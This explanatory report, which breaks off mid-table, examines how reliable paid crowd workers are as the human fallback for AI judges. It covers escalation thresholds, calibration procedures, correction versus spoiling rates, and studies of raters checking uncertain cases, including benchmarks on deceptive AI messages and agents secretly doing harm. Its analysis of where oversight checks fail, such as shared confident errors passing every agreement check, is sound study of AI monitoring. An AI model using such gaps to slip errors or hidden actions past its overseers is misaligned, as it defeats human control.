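# Paid crowds as the human fallback in AI oversight: how reliable they are

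## What the human fallback does and what would make it real oversight

A human fallback is a group of people who decide the cases that an AI model cannot settle with confidence. Companies use one when they have more AI output than their staff can check, such as chatbot replies, answers on a safety test, or pictures from an image generator. An AI judge, which is a model that labels, scores or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of a person, does most of the checking. When the judge's confidence in an answer is low, the system escalates the case, meaning that it passes the case to someone or something else for a decision. The people who decide escalated cases, called the fallback layer, are often crowd workers, who label or rate items through a platform or a vendor and are paid by the task or by the hour.

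Safety researchers have a reason besides cost to let an AI do the judging. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that a system gets harder to supervise as its abilities exceed the overseer's, especially at machine speed and scale. For sufficiently powerful systems, their plan uses AI to help with oversight rather than relying purely on humans.

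When people serve as the fallback, they are there mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. The fallback is a second check if the workers use their own judgment. If they return the AI's answer without any judgment that could have led to a different one, they are rubber-stamping, and the company is paying for human approval of a machine's decision. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

### One case through the pipeline

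In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a small child can have, and the chatbot replies with a number. An AI judge must label the reply "acceptable" or "unsafe" under the company's policy. It picks "acceptable" with a confidence of 0.58, which is below the company's threshold of 0.80, so the label stays provisional and the case joins a queue. Three workers read the question, the reply and the policy, and each picks a label. Two pick "unsafe", so the fallback layer returns "unsafe" in place of the AI judge's label.

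A label's effect depends on how it is used. In training, it becomes an example from which the chatbot or the AI judge learns. In evaluation, it changes a score, such as the share of unsafe replies in a test before release. In moderation, it determines whether a reply or a post stays up. A wrong label in moderation may affect one conversation, but a wrong label in the judge's training data can make the judge confident about the same mistake next time, so the case is not sent to the crowd.

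Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has sold this pipeline as a product called Amazon Augmented AI. In the tutorial in AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, a customer sends an image to human review whenever the confidence of Amazon's image-moderation model falls below 98 out of 100. The customer decides how many workers see each item. The service stores their answers, which the customer can use to train the model further. The built-in versions handle images and scanned forms. For any other model, which could include an AI judge, the customer writes the rule for when a case goes to people. AWS stopped taking new customers for the service on July 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

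### Who the workers are

AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs* listed three workforces customers could choose from: an outside labelling company, their own employees, or the Mechanical Turk marketplace, which is no longer an option.

Mechanical Turk was the best-known open marketplace, a site where buyers posted small tasks and registered workers chose which to do. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that it opened in 2005 and that tasks paid a few cents each. An undated count by Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), it closed permanently on September 30, 2026, both as a marketplace and as a source of workers for Augmented AI.

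Prolific began as a research panel. A panel company keeps a standing list of registered people and their background details, so a researcher can ask for, say, two hundred native Spanish speakers over forty. Academics use Prolific for surveys and experiments, and The Next Web also names it among the firms that now recruit people to train models.

Most of the money seems to have moved to contractor pools, made up of crowd workers whom a vendor recruits and manages for an AI company. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen of this kind, with rates that can exceed $150 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody,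 puts the company's network at more than five million experts, though far fewer are at work at any one time. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), cites Mercor as saying the figure is about 30,000 professionals a week, or roughly one in 170 of the network if both numbers are current.

Much of the research on crowd workers studied people on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, who were often answering surveys. A company that hires through a vendor in late 2026 gets people with different skills and pay, who work under a manager. The findings may also apply to these workers, but that needs to be shown.

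### What rating work looks like

The most detailed recent picture of a contractor pool comes from leaked documents about OpenAI. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations. A worker picks a task from a dashboard and reads the prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests above it. The worker writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT. Writing this down first makes the worker commit to an interpretation of the request before grading any reply.

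Much of the rating concerns the style of replies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays Cox's reporting, lists the faults reviewers look for: flattery, condescension, emojis, "AI-speak", and claims to a human life, such as opening a reply with "as a chef, I like to...". Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but otherwise do not grade accuracy. They earned more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted.

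Project Lily is rating work, and there is no public evidence that it is an escalation layer. Cox does not report that an AI judge picks the conversations or gives provisional ratings that the contractors could overturn. The project is also separate from OpenAI's review of users it detects planning to hurt others. Within Project Lily, the contractors themselves must escalate any task that raises a possible safety concern or contains personal information.

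It is still a useful model of the job, since a worker in a fallback layer would probably use a similar dashboard and rulebook. That worker might not know which kind of work it was. Katya, the pseudonym of a former content marketer in the 凤凰网 feature, joined a Mercor project whose managers referred only to "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. Her next Mercor job was to score chatbot conversations with real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She could not tell from such a task whether an AI had already scored the same conversation, so an auditor has to get that information from whoever built the pipeline.

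### Three conditions for real oversight

The fallback layer counts as oversight only if it has all three of independence, competence and authority. The worker's judgment must not derive from the AI, the worker must be competent on these particular cases, and the worker's answer must be able to overturn the AI's.

A worker's judgment can lose its independence from the model's in several ways. AWS's *JSON Schema for Human Loop Activation Conditions in Amazon Augmented AI* describes a default worker page that includes the model's own answer in low-confidence cases, so a person checking a scanned form starts from the model's reading. Workers don't have to copy that answer, but copying is the easiest way to finish. If the model failed to find a required field at all, the same product sends the worker the form with none of the model's readings attached. Workers can also privately paste the case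 into a chatbot. Cox (2026) found, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that vendors have dismissed OpenAI contractors for using AI. Management can weaken independence too. If a vendor scores workers by how often they match the AI judge, those who think for themselves will get low scores, and the vendor will eventually lose them.

Independence in this sense depends on where the judgment comes from. Two people who have never seen the AI's answer may make the same mistake as the AI because the case misleads all of them in the same way. Their judgments are still independent, but they aren't much help on that case, which is a failure of competence.

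Workers need to be competent on the escalated cases, which are unrepresentative because the AI judge has already handled those it could decide with high confidence. A worker who gets 95% of ordinary items right may do far worse on the rest, and a case on which the machine has low confidence may be no easier for a person. Credentials help only when they match the subject of the case, so an attorney at $400 an hour may be excellent on a question about tenancy law and no better than anyone else on a chemistry answer or a joke in Malay.

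Human reviewers don't necessarily have authority over the system that consults them, though people often assume they do. Augmented AI puts the workers' answers in a storage folder, from which the customer's own software can fetch them. Whoever wrote that software decides whether the answers replace the model's label. The answers could go unused in many ways. The software might require all three workers to agree before it changes anything, or it might publish the post an hour before they answer. A team cleaning up training data might throw out every item on which the human and the AI disagreed, on the theory that such items are noisy. Every remaining row would then have a human label that matches the AI's, so the dataset would contain no human corrections.

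### Why the agreement rate is a poor test

The most readily available figure is how often the workers agree with the AI judge. A high rate doesn't prove that the workers are rubber-stamping, as sceptics are tempted to conclude, or that they are doing good work, as vendors may prefer to believe.

Suppose the system escalates 1,000 cases with two possible labels, and the AI's provisional answer is right on 900 of them. (A threshold as high as 98 could well sweep in many correct answers.) A careful crew overturns 80 of the 100 errors and mistakenly overturns 20 of the 900 correct answers. With 100 disagreements, its agreement rate with the AI is 90%, and 960 cases end up right. Another crew reads nothing and, to appear to be working, picks the other label on one case in ten at random. On average, it overturns 10 of the errors and 90 of the correct answers. Its agreement rate is also 90%, but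 only 820 cases end up right, 80 fewer than if the company had kept the AI's answers.

Because the AI is right 90% of the time here, even perfect workers would agree with it 90% of the time. Workers who approve everything would agree 100% of the time, but so would honest workers on a batch where the AI happened to make no mistakes. The agreement rate combines the crowd's responses when the AI is wrong with its responses when the AI is right, and these need to be counted separately.

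### Correction, spoiling and the net gain

The correction rate, c, is the share of the AI's errors that the crowd gets right, and the spoiling rate, s, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the crowd gets wrong. Both rates count only escalated cases. The crowd's answer is the final one that the fallback layer returns, after any vote. The careful crew above has a c of 80% and an s of about 2%, while the random clickers have 10% for both.

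Let a be the AI's accuracy on the escalated cases. The AI is wrong on a share 1 − a of them, and the crowd repairs a fraction c of those, which adds (1 − a)c to the number of right answers. The AI is right on a share a, and the crowd ruins a fraction s of those, which takes away a·s. So the change in accuracy from asking the crowd is:

net gain = (1 − a)c − a·s

With a = 0.6, c = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the change in accuracy is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. Out of 100 escalated cases, the AI had 60 right. The crowd corrects 28 of the 40 errors but changes 18 of the 60 correct answers to wrong ones, which leaves 70 right, a gain of 10 percentage points. This gain applies only to escalated cases, so if the system escalates one case in ten, accuracy over all cases rises by one percentage point.

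In this example c and s add up to 1, so the crowd is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI was. Workers whose errors are unrelated to the AI's should produce this pattern, and the net gain is then the crowd's accuracy minus the AI's. Workers who rubber-stamp the AI's answers have c = 0 and s = 0, so they add no accuracy but still cost the full price. Workers who flip a coin between two labels are independent of the AI, but with a = 0.6 they lower accuracy by 10 points.

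The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong in moderation, where a missed threat can do far more harm than a joke taken down by mistake. A company can correct for this by weighting the two terms. A harder problem is that both rates assume there is a right answer. There is one for a dose of painkiller, but whether a reply is "appropriately warm", one of the qualities Project Lily's reviewers look for, may depend only on what the rulebook required that week.

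The net gain is positive only when c/s > a/(1 − a). At a = 0.6 the correction rate has to be more than one and a half times the spoiling rate, and at a = 0.9 more than nine times. The crowd that added 10 points at a = 0.6 breaks even at 0.7, and at 0.9 it lowers accuracy by 20 points. Installing a better AI judge can therefore make a useful fallback harmful, even if the same workers perform as well as before. The exception is a better judge that also escalates fewer and harder cases, which keeps a low.

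## Deciding which cases go to the crowd

The rule for picking cases determines how accurate the AI judge is on the cases workers see, so it strongly affects whether a given crowd is worth paying. The painkiller example used the simplest rule, which escalates every case with a confidence below 0.80. That would work well if the judge were right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.80, but AI judges are often overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 tended to report confidence of 90% or more and were right much less often. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on how confidence was measured.

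A company can avoid this problem by measuring how often the judge is right when its confidence score is high, rather than relying on what the score is supposed to mean. In this approach, which researchers call selective evaluation, the judge's label counts if its confidence is above a tested threshold, and otherwise the judge abstains.

### Testing a threshold against human labels

The test needs a calibration set, which is a few hundred cases with human labels, drawn from the same stream as the cases the judge will later decide. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use it like this:

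1. The judge labels every calibration case and gives each label a confidence, c(x), between 0 and 1.
2. The user picks α, the highest rate of disagreement with humans they will tolerate, and δ, the chance they will accept of missing that target.
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as λ = 0.999, the procedure takes the calibration cases with confidence of at least λ and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human label.
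4. From that count it computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If the bound is no higher than α, it lowers λ a little and repeats the count. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last λ that passed.

For a new case x, the system accepts the judge's label if c(x) ≥ λ and escalates the case otherwise. The guarantee is

P(judge's label = human label | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set. If several people labelled a case, the human label is the majority's. Coverage is the share of all cases that clear the threshold, so one minus the coverage is the workload left for the fallback.

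The upper bound in step 4 guards against a calibration set that happens to make the judge look more reliable than it is. For example, if α = δ = 0.10, 100 calibration cases clear the threshold, and the judge disagrees with the humans on six of them, the threshold fails even though 6% is below 10%. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce six or fewer disagreements about 12% of the time, which is more often than δ allows. With five disagreements, the corresponding probability is about 6%, and the threshold passes.

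Jung and colleagues tried this on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement with humans. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often each rule met the target.

| Rule for accepting a label | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's confidence is at least 0.9, taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
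| GPT-4's threshold met the target on the calibration set, with no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full procedure with the margin, using GPT-4 and two cheaper judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Calibrating without the margin works about half the time. Adding the margin seems to reduce coverage by only about two points here, although the last row also uses different judges.

### How much the judge can keep

The guarantee holds for almost any confidence score, even a bad one. But with a bad score, the judge abstains on nearly every case, which is expensive if people have to decide those cases instead.

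To get a better confidence score, Jung and colleagues use simulated annotators. They show the judge five examples of one person's past choices and ask how that person would label the new case, then do the same with four other sets of examples. The confidence score is the average probability of the favoured answer, so it drops when the simulated people disagree. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the improvement may have little to do with imitating people, because the gap still fell to 0.113 when the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones.

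*Trust or Escalate* starts each case with a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and passes it to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the earlier model isn't confident. If GPT-4 isn't confident either, the case gets no label. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies, this cascade labeled 63.2% of cases at a target of 85% agreement and left the other 36.8% unlabeled. GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the labeled cases. People supplied the calibration labels but did not serve as a fallback.

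*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) increases the coverage of a single judge. Judges often favour whichever reply comes first, so SCOPE has the judge compare each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives reply A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 70%, and the case is correctly treated as doubtful. SCOPE then turns the average into an uncertainty score that is highest when the average is 50%.

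SCOPE's calibration rule is also more lenient. Each accepted calibration case adds 1 − α to a running total if the judge is wrong and subtracts α if the judge is right, and the total must end at −1 or lower. With α = 0.10 and 100 accepted cases, that permits nine errors, against five under the procedure of Jung and colleagues. But its guarantee is weaker, because SCOPE keeps the error rate below α on average over many possible calibration sets, while a company usually draws only one. When Badshah and colleagues ran SCOPE on a specialised judge, the error rate on one benchmark averaged 9.8% across splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

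SCOPE's coverage at that 10% target depended heavily on the material. The four main judges kept 43% to 58% of Chatbot Arena comparisons and 59% to 98% of those in RewardBench, an easier benchmark. The two smaller judges kept only 14% and 20% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, and 2% and 11% in JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, maths and code. Halving the tolerated error to 5% also cut the largest judge's coverage on the benchmark MT-Bench from 54% to 7%. These were open models from 2024, and current judges would presumably keep more, but anyone planning a safety pipeline around a 10% escalation rate should check what error target that rate implies.

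SCOPE reached most of its coverage with about 200 calibration labels, so calibration needn't cost much. But the labels have to be accurate. When Badshah and colleagues flipped a random 10% of them, the largest judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 2%, since even a perfect judge would then disagree with one label in ten. Random mistakes therefore send more cases to the human fallback, which is wasteful but fairly safe. Labels that workers copied from an AI would do the opposite, because they would make the judge look more accurate than it is and so loosen the threshold.

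The calibration cases also have to resemble the later ones. Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on RewardBench and applied them to the two harder benchmarks, where the error rate among accepted cases was between 15% and 20% instead of 10%. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change: the later cases contained replies from chatbots missing from the calibration set, and their guarantee held. So new kinds of questions probably require a new calibration set, though new chatbots may not.

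### Routing labels for training

Routing is a little different when the labels will train a model. These are usually preference labels, which record which of two replies a person prefers. Not every label has to be right, and the aim is to spend a small budget for human labels on the pairs where they improve the training data most.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have an AI label every pair of replies. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that fits those labels, then rank the pairs by how strongly the scores support the label. They keep the AI's labels at the top of the ranking. They reverse the labels at the very bottom, where the scores strongly favor the other reply, without human review. People label the pairs just above this bottom group, and each human label counts four times in the next round of training. The cycle then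 repeats.

With human labels on 6% of the pairs (nearly 10,000) in HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot comparisons, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of the pairs in a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. On HH-RLHF, each human label on a chosen pair produced about sixteen times the improvement of a label on a random pair.

However, no worker labelled these pairs for the experiment. The "human" answers were labels that Xu and colleagues had taken from the public datasets and altered. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the ones it scored as wrong, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The altered labels then served as the ground truth, so the simulated worker was always right. Xu and colleagues altered the labels because they found that the original mistakes were mixed in with the hard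 cases that their method sends to people. Real workers who were right on 70% of those pairs would mislabel the other 30%, and each wrong label would also count four times.

Hybrid preference routing divides the labelling in a similar way. People label selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and the model trains on both (Miranda and colleagues, 2025). *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds to this method a rule for sharing the budget among people with different preferences, so that the AI doesn't serve some of them badly. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels throughout. The humans were again simulated. The training experiments used synthetic preferences, and a "query" to a person meant looking up the dataset's answer.

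*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by contrast, used labels from actual people. Fewer than twenty trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, worked for about nine months. Fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of percent of the final pool, went through full human verification, and automatic methods curated tens of millions more. Human annotation cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The paper shows that a small human share is workable with a small trained team, some of whom had a stake in the result, but such a team is very different from an open marketplace.

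### What the crowd adds to the total

The guarantees cover only accepted cases, so they would hold whether the escalated cases were sent to experts, sent to people clicking at random, or discarded. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when it is unsure and flags the case for human review if that doesn't help, but a footnote reads "We do not implement human review". In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), human review is optional.

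Suppose the judge receives 10,000 items. It accepts 9,000 and is right on 95% of them. It escalates the other 1,000, on which its provisional answers are right 60% of the time.

| Who decides the escalated cases | Errors among the 9,000 accepted | Errors among the 1,000 escalated | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own provisional answers | 450 | 400 | 850 |
| Workers who are right 70% of the time | 450 | 300 | 750 |
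| Workers who are never wrong | 450 | 0 | 450 |

The ordinary crowd removes 100 errors out of 850, or about 12%. Even a perfect crowd would leave 450 errors, because they are in cases no one reviews.

Escalating more cases can add errors instead of removing them. Suppose the company raises the threshold so that another 1,000 items go to the crowd, and the judge was right on 80% of these. They contain 200 of the 450 errors among accepted cases. If the workers are right on 70% of them too, they return 300 errors, and the total rises back to 850, the same as with no crowd. Meanwhile, the error rate among accepted cases has dropped from 5% to about 3%. The guarantee covers only that rate, so the system appears to have improved. Workers may well do better on these items, which are probably easier, but they would have to be right more than 80% of the time to reduce the total.

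So the threshold should depend on the crowd as well as the judge. Setting it requires measuring how accurate people are on the cases an AI is unsure of, and calibrating the judge does not measure this.

It also helps to know why the judge is unsure. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, distinguish uncertainty caused by a lack of similar training data from uncertainty caused by disagreement among people. Their system consults a stronger AI only for the first kind, on the grounds that a second opinion can do little to resolve disagreement. The same reasoning should apply when the second opinion is human. A plain confidence score mixes the two kinds, and using simulated annotators may even favour cases of disagreement, since it lowers the confidence where people would be expected to split. In a side study by Jung and colleagues, paid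 annotators did agree with one another less on the cases the judges had left undecided. A company that escalates by such a score may therefore pay for many votes on questions that are matters of taste.

### Confident errors

The company accepts 450 wrong answers because confidence is an imperfect guide to error. It sends 1,000 cases to people and catches 400 of the 850 errors, whereas a perfect guide would have let it send exactly the 850 wrong answers. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports the same problem with an AI critic that chose which machine-made labels people should check. A budget for human checks equal to the AI's error rate would have been enough for a perfect critic, but the real one missed some wrong labels. Adding a 10% buffer to the budget nearly closed the resulting gap in the trained models' accuracy on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

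Another way to find confident errors is to ask a different model. Ding and colleagues do this when they choose comparisons. Let p be the AI's probability that a person prefers the first reply, and let μ be the average probability from three other models. Treating μ as the truth, the expected squared error of the AI's prediction is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

An undecided AI (p = 0.5) scores 0.25 whatever the others predict. An AI with p = 0.9 scores 0.09 if the others also average 0.9, but 0.65 if they average 0.2. A confident prediction that other models contradict therefore scores higher than an undecided one, whereas a rule based on the AI's own confidence would accept it. The pair-sorting method in *RLTHF* can also catch some confident mistakes, since it never uses the first AI's confidence. But its reward model is trained on that AI's labels, so it will probably repeat the AI's consistent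 mistakes.

All of this depends on the other models not making the same mistake, and they often do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases that a specialised judge called Decider got wrong with high confidence. The median rating from three general-purpose AI judges matched Decider's wrong answer in 73 of them. With a similar judge, Jev, the three repeated its errors more often when it was confident. They gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time across its errors on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. On its confident errors, they did so in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected from independent judges.

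*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same tendency on a larger panel. The errors of its ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, enough to reduce the information they provided to about that of 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. A second model is still worth consulting because it catches some confident errors at low cost. But errors the models share will pass every check based on confidence or on agreement between models, so people will see them only if the company also sends out a random sample of the cases it has accepted.

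## How accurately people judge the cases an AI is unsure of

Escalation relies on people doing better than the AI judge on cases where its confidence is low. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this with paid raters from Prolific. The raters beat the AI on its uncertain cases in fact-checking, but did no better than the AI on a mixed set of hard questions. On a set of safety tasks, the result varied by task. Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies, so they aren't fully independent, but they used different AI models and mostly different material.

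### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI judge fact-check the same 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotes and give a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. It checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, which can't be below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

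The 475 raters had been screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. After a tutorial and a short quiz, they researched the sentences online, and an average of 5.5 people rated each one. Their ratings were scored against the majority verdict of three people from a separate pool trained in fact-checking.

| Sentences | AI judge | Raters' majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 (1,638 sentences) | about 92% | about 82% |
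| AI confidence of 0.62 or lower (280 sentences) | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The top row, which follows from the other two, shows that people also found the AI's uncertain cases harder than the rest. People's accuracy fell by about 11 points on these cases, but the AI's fell by more than 30, so it was worth asking people.

Jain and colleagues used the raters' vote when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict otherwise. This combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, 1.6 points better than the AI alone, and made about 30 fewer errors than the AI's 236. The raters' vote could not correct about 125 of the AI's errors because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above 0.62.

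The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, although the raters and AI together also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74. The raters' overall score is also somewhat uncertain, because an appendix gives it as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. Both figures are lower than the AI's score.

### Giving the raters some of the AI's work

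Besides a verdict, the AI judge produced search results, quotes and reasoning, some of which might help a person even when the verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could mislead them.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount only when raters saw the search results and the quotes the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. The table compares these raters with unaided raters and with a group that saw everything except the confidence score. The rates are for individual raters, before any vote.

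| What raters saw | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 61.5% | 28.7% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 64.0% | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | about 45% | 14% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the group's other two figures. Seeing the verdict stopped many raters from overturning correct answers, but also from correcting wrong ones. Raters also over-relied on the verdict when it came with only a confidence score. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%). A debate format, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, also made little difference (64.9%), possibly because raters ignored so much text.

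The evidence that quotes helped is fairly weak, because it is one result at p = 0.023 from a test of nine kinds of help. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and quotes no longer helped them. Their unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 74.1%, slightly higher than the earlier group's accuracy with quotes. Seeing everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

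The study's best combined result, 91.3%, came from a round between these two, in which raters saw quotes and many may have practiced in earlier rounds. In the last round, the combination reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotes. So practice may help about as much as the quotes, although weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds.

### Harder and more varied tasks

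Fact-checking suits a crowd because anyone with a search engine can make progress on it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions from nine benchmarks, including graduate-level science, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people from Prolific took part.

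On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for a majority vote of the raters and 28.4% for single raters. People did better than the AI on searchable facts, 45% to 30%, but there were only 20 such questions. On the eleven questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, neither the AI nor the majority vote got any right. Across all 952 test questions, the best rule for combining people and AI added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's 68.9% accuracy, too small a gain for the study to detect reliably.

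Low confidence was especially uninformative on the deception tasks, where it predicted the AI's errors no better than chance. Escalating low-confidence cases on those tasks would send people no more of the AI's errors than escalating a random sample of the same size.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on oversight work. It covers 3,957 cases from eight datasets, with 416 raters from a Prolific pool for AI tasks. Three people judged each case under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the crowd's. The two main AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives accuracy on the test cases for unaided raters, for Sonnet, and for the best of three rules for choosing between their answers based on confidence.

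| Dataset | What the rater decides | Crowd | Sonnet | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | The answer to a factual question that takes some searching | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 71% | 73% | 74% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 47% | 47% | 48% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent is secretly doing something harmful | 60% | 69% | 70% |
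| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 46% | 53% | 53% |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 85% | 78% | 79% |
| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a reasoning or language puzzle | 40% | 49% | 47% |
| Diff-Aware | The answer to a question about bias, from legal and medical sources | 38% | 84% | 81% |
| All test cases | | 65% | 67% | 68% |

Combining human and AI judgments helped clearly on FACTS and slightly on CulturalBench. Even on FACTS, a company would have done better by switching to Gemini, which scored 89% on its own.

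SafeAgent is the more worrying case because the crowd did better than Sonnet, but combining their answers lost most of that advantage. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule that compared the two sources' confidence kept Sonnet's answer and lost 39 corrections on unsafe tasks.

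Over all 3,957 cases, the crowd was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always picking the right source would in principle have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers to a question agreed, the crowd was more accurate than Sonnet on CulturalBench but less accurate on BBEH-Safety. Where their answers differed, the crowd was right on 33 CulturalBench questions and Sonnet on 17. On BBEH-Safety, the crowd was right on 11 and Sonnet on 17. Gemini's results showed the same pattern. For each kind of task it escalates, a company therefore has to measure separately how the crowd compares with the model.

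### Help that raised accuracy but lost corrections

In the study's other two conditions, raters had help from an AI. In one, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to fill in the rest themselves.

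| Help | Crowd's accuracy | Correction rate, unaided | Correction rate, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The correction rates cover all the errors of the model that gave the help, including its confident ones. Gemini's help raised the crowd's accuracy slightly from 62.5%, but the crowd corrected about two-fifths fewer of Gemini's errors than it did unaided. Accuracy rose because the crowd agreed with Gemini more often when Gemini was right, which adds little for a company that already has Gemini's answer.

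In one Liar's Bench conversation, for example, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters correctly called the second message deceptive. Of the three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, two called it honest, even though the list included the correct answer. Across Liar's Bench, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

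Shi and colleagues could not show that they had assigned raters to conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from the raters themselves. The AI helpers also had no web search, which probably explains much of a 26-point fall on FACTS among raters who saw candidate answers. Still, the fall in correction rates is consistent with the results for fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

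### Three reasons a case is hard

Some cases need expertise, some need time or evidence that anyone could find with enough effort, and some are matters on which reasonable people disagree. Hiring more workers helps mainly with cases that need time or evidence.

Suppose a health chatbot gives three replies, and workers must label each one:

- The chatbot states the maximum dose on a medicine's leaflet. Anyone can look this up, though some workers will find an old leaflet or give up, so each has a 70% chance of being right.
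- The chatbot says that two drugs are safe to take together. This is false but sounds plausible, and only 30% of people without training would reject it.
- The chatbot gives accurate advice in a blunt tone. Half of all readers find it rude.

If workers judge independently, the chance that a majority is right on the first two replies changes with the number of votes:

| Workers voting | Leaflet dose | Drug combination |
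|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
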